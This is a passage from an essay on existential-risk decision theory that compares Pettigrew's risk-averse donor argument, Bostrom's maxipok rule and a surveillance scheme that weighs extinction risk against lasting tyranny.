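1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)¹·⁵ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.

The miserable future now has nearly five times the weight of the happy one, so the donor should pay to hasten extinction.

Pettigrew suggests that this may apply even to donors who don't mind risk. He describes a climber leading a roped party of eight up a mountain. Five would accept the danger of going on and three would not. He thinks she should turn back, because a choice that could seriously harm other people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Since most people dislike risk, a donor who chooses on behalf of humanity should be cautious too.

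He doesn't recommend hastening extinction and says that he doesn't know what to conclude. Many people will think the result refutes one of the premises. The result also depends on his estimates. If the miserable future were a thousand times less likely than the happy one, instead of a hundred times, the same cautious donor should prevent extinction. The same is true if art, science and other achievements make the happy future two or three times as valuable as its happiness alone. For a slightly more cautious donor, they would have to add much more value.

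Risk aversion has much less effect on the policing scheme. Under the same rule, the break-even value of t moves only from 0.5 to 0.49. The rule changes Pettigrew's case so much because the best and worst futures in that case are both extremely improbable.

### Futures between perfect and worthless

The 2026 paper *Beyond Existential Risk* uses another world government to show the problem with trying only to prevent existential catastrophes. In its example, terrorists have biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but its lasting authoritarian control would make the future 5 per cent less valuable. If survival without the government is worth 1, creating it lowers the expected value of the future from 0.99 to 0.95. Under Bostrom's maxipok rule, the government is still the better choice, because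 the rule considers only the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

Under maxipok, whether to adopt the policing scheme depends on whether the tyranny counts as a catastrophe. If it does, the scheme raises the total risk from 10 to 11 per cent, so maxipok implies rejecting it. If the tyranny is too mild to count, the scheme lowers the risk from 5 to 4 per cent, so maxipok implies adopting it. A small change in t near the boundary could reverse the advice, even though it would hardly change how good the future would be.

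The rule would work better if nearly all likely futures were either excellent or almost worthless. Bostrom has suggested that many fairly good civilizations would gradually approach the best possible one. *Beyond Existential Risk* offers a permanent dictatorship as a counterexample. A dictator might learn what was good and not care, or might avoid learning it so as not to have a change of heart. The society's value could therefore lie almost anywhere between the best and the worst, depending on what the dictator wanted.

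A limit on how good a future can be could also make the rule work, since many different futures might come close to the maximum. But according to the paper, it is very implausible that there is also a limit on how bad a future can be. Without one, a future in which someone used all 10²² star systems within reach to create suffering could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Even a minuscule chance of such a future would then make humanity's survival bad in expectation. This resembles Pettigrew's conclusion but doesn't depend on risk aversion.

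The paper recommends paying attention to any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. The policing scheme would meet this threshold whether t is 0.2 or 0.8. The threshold is a better way to choose what to study than maxipok, but it doesn't determine whether to adopt the scheme.

### Actions that might help in both scenarios

One response is to look for actions that reduce both risks, or that reduce one without increasing the other much. The formula for the policing scheme gives a test for such actions. If tyranny is no worse than extinction, a policy is worthwhile whenever it lowers the risk of extinction by more than it raises the risk of tyranny. If tyranny is as bad as a good future is good, the reduction in extinction risk has to be more than twice the increase in tyranny risk. Applying the test doesn't require an exact value of t, but it does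 require a rough estimate of both changes in risk.

Narrow precautions are the most likely to do more good than harm. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that fewer laboratories would need their own synthesis machines. This covers only some dangers, but it gives a government far less power than requiring everyone to wear a camera. If such a measure lowered the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and raised the risk of tyranny by 0.01 percentage points, it would be harmful only if the tyranny were more than nine times as bad as a good future is good.

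Research could also help, because learning the value of t before deciding on the policing scheme would prevent a mistake. If 0.2 and 0.8 are equally likely, adopting the policy without knowing which is correct gains nothing on average. A government that knew t would adopt it only when t was 0.8, for an average gain of 0.3 per cent of the future's value. But it is hard to see how anyone could measure t, and some research creates the danger that it investigates. Nielsen tells how the nuclear weapons designer Ted Taylor described a crude bomb to a journalist while leaving out important details, and a physicist who read the interview then worked out a design. A search for the easiest way to build a destructive nanomachine could well create a similar danger, though studies of how to limit a police force's power are unlikely to.

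To keep options open, *Beyond Existential Risk* proposes that major international laws should expire unless governments renew them, and that states should temporarily ban the settlement of space. But an expiry date after ten years wouldn't stop the dictator the paper describes, who secures power for only ten years, uses that time to gain twenty more, and by then has AI that can make the regime permanent. Delay can also close options, since a government that puts off building any defence may not have time to build one later.

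In 2002 Bostrom listed peace, international cooperation and traditions that help democracies prosper as good in almost all scenarios. Peace removes some of the reasons to build dangerous weapons, and strong democratic traditions make it harder for anyone to misuse the police. The case for cooperation is less clear, because the treaties that prevent an arms race could also be steps towards the single government Caplan fears. Bostrom also noted that a million dollars could at that time greatly increase the amount of research on existential risk, but would have almost no effect if spent on world peace. A precaution can therefore help in both scenarios and still be a poor use of a particular donor's money.
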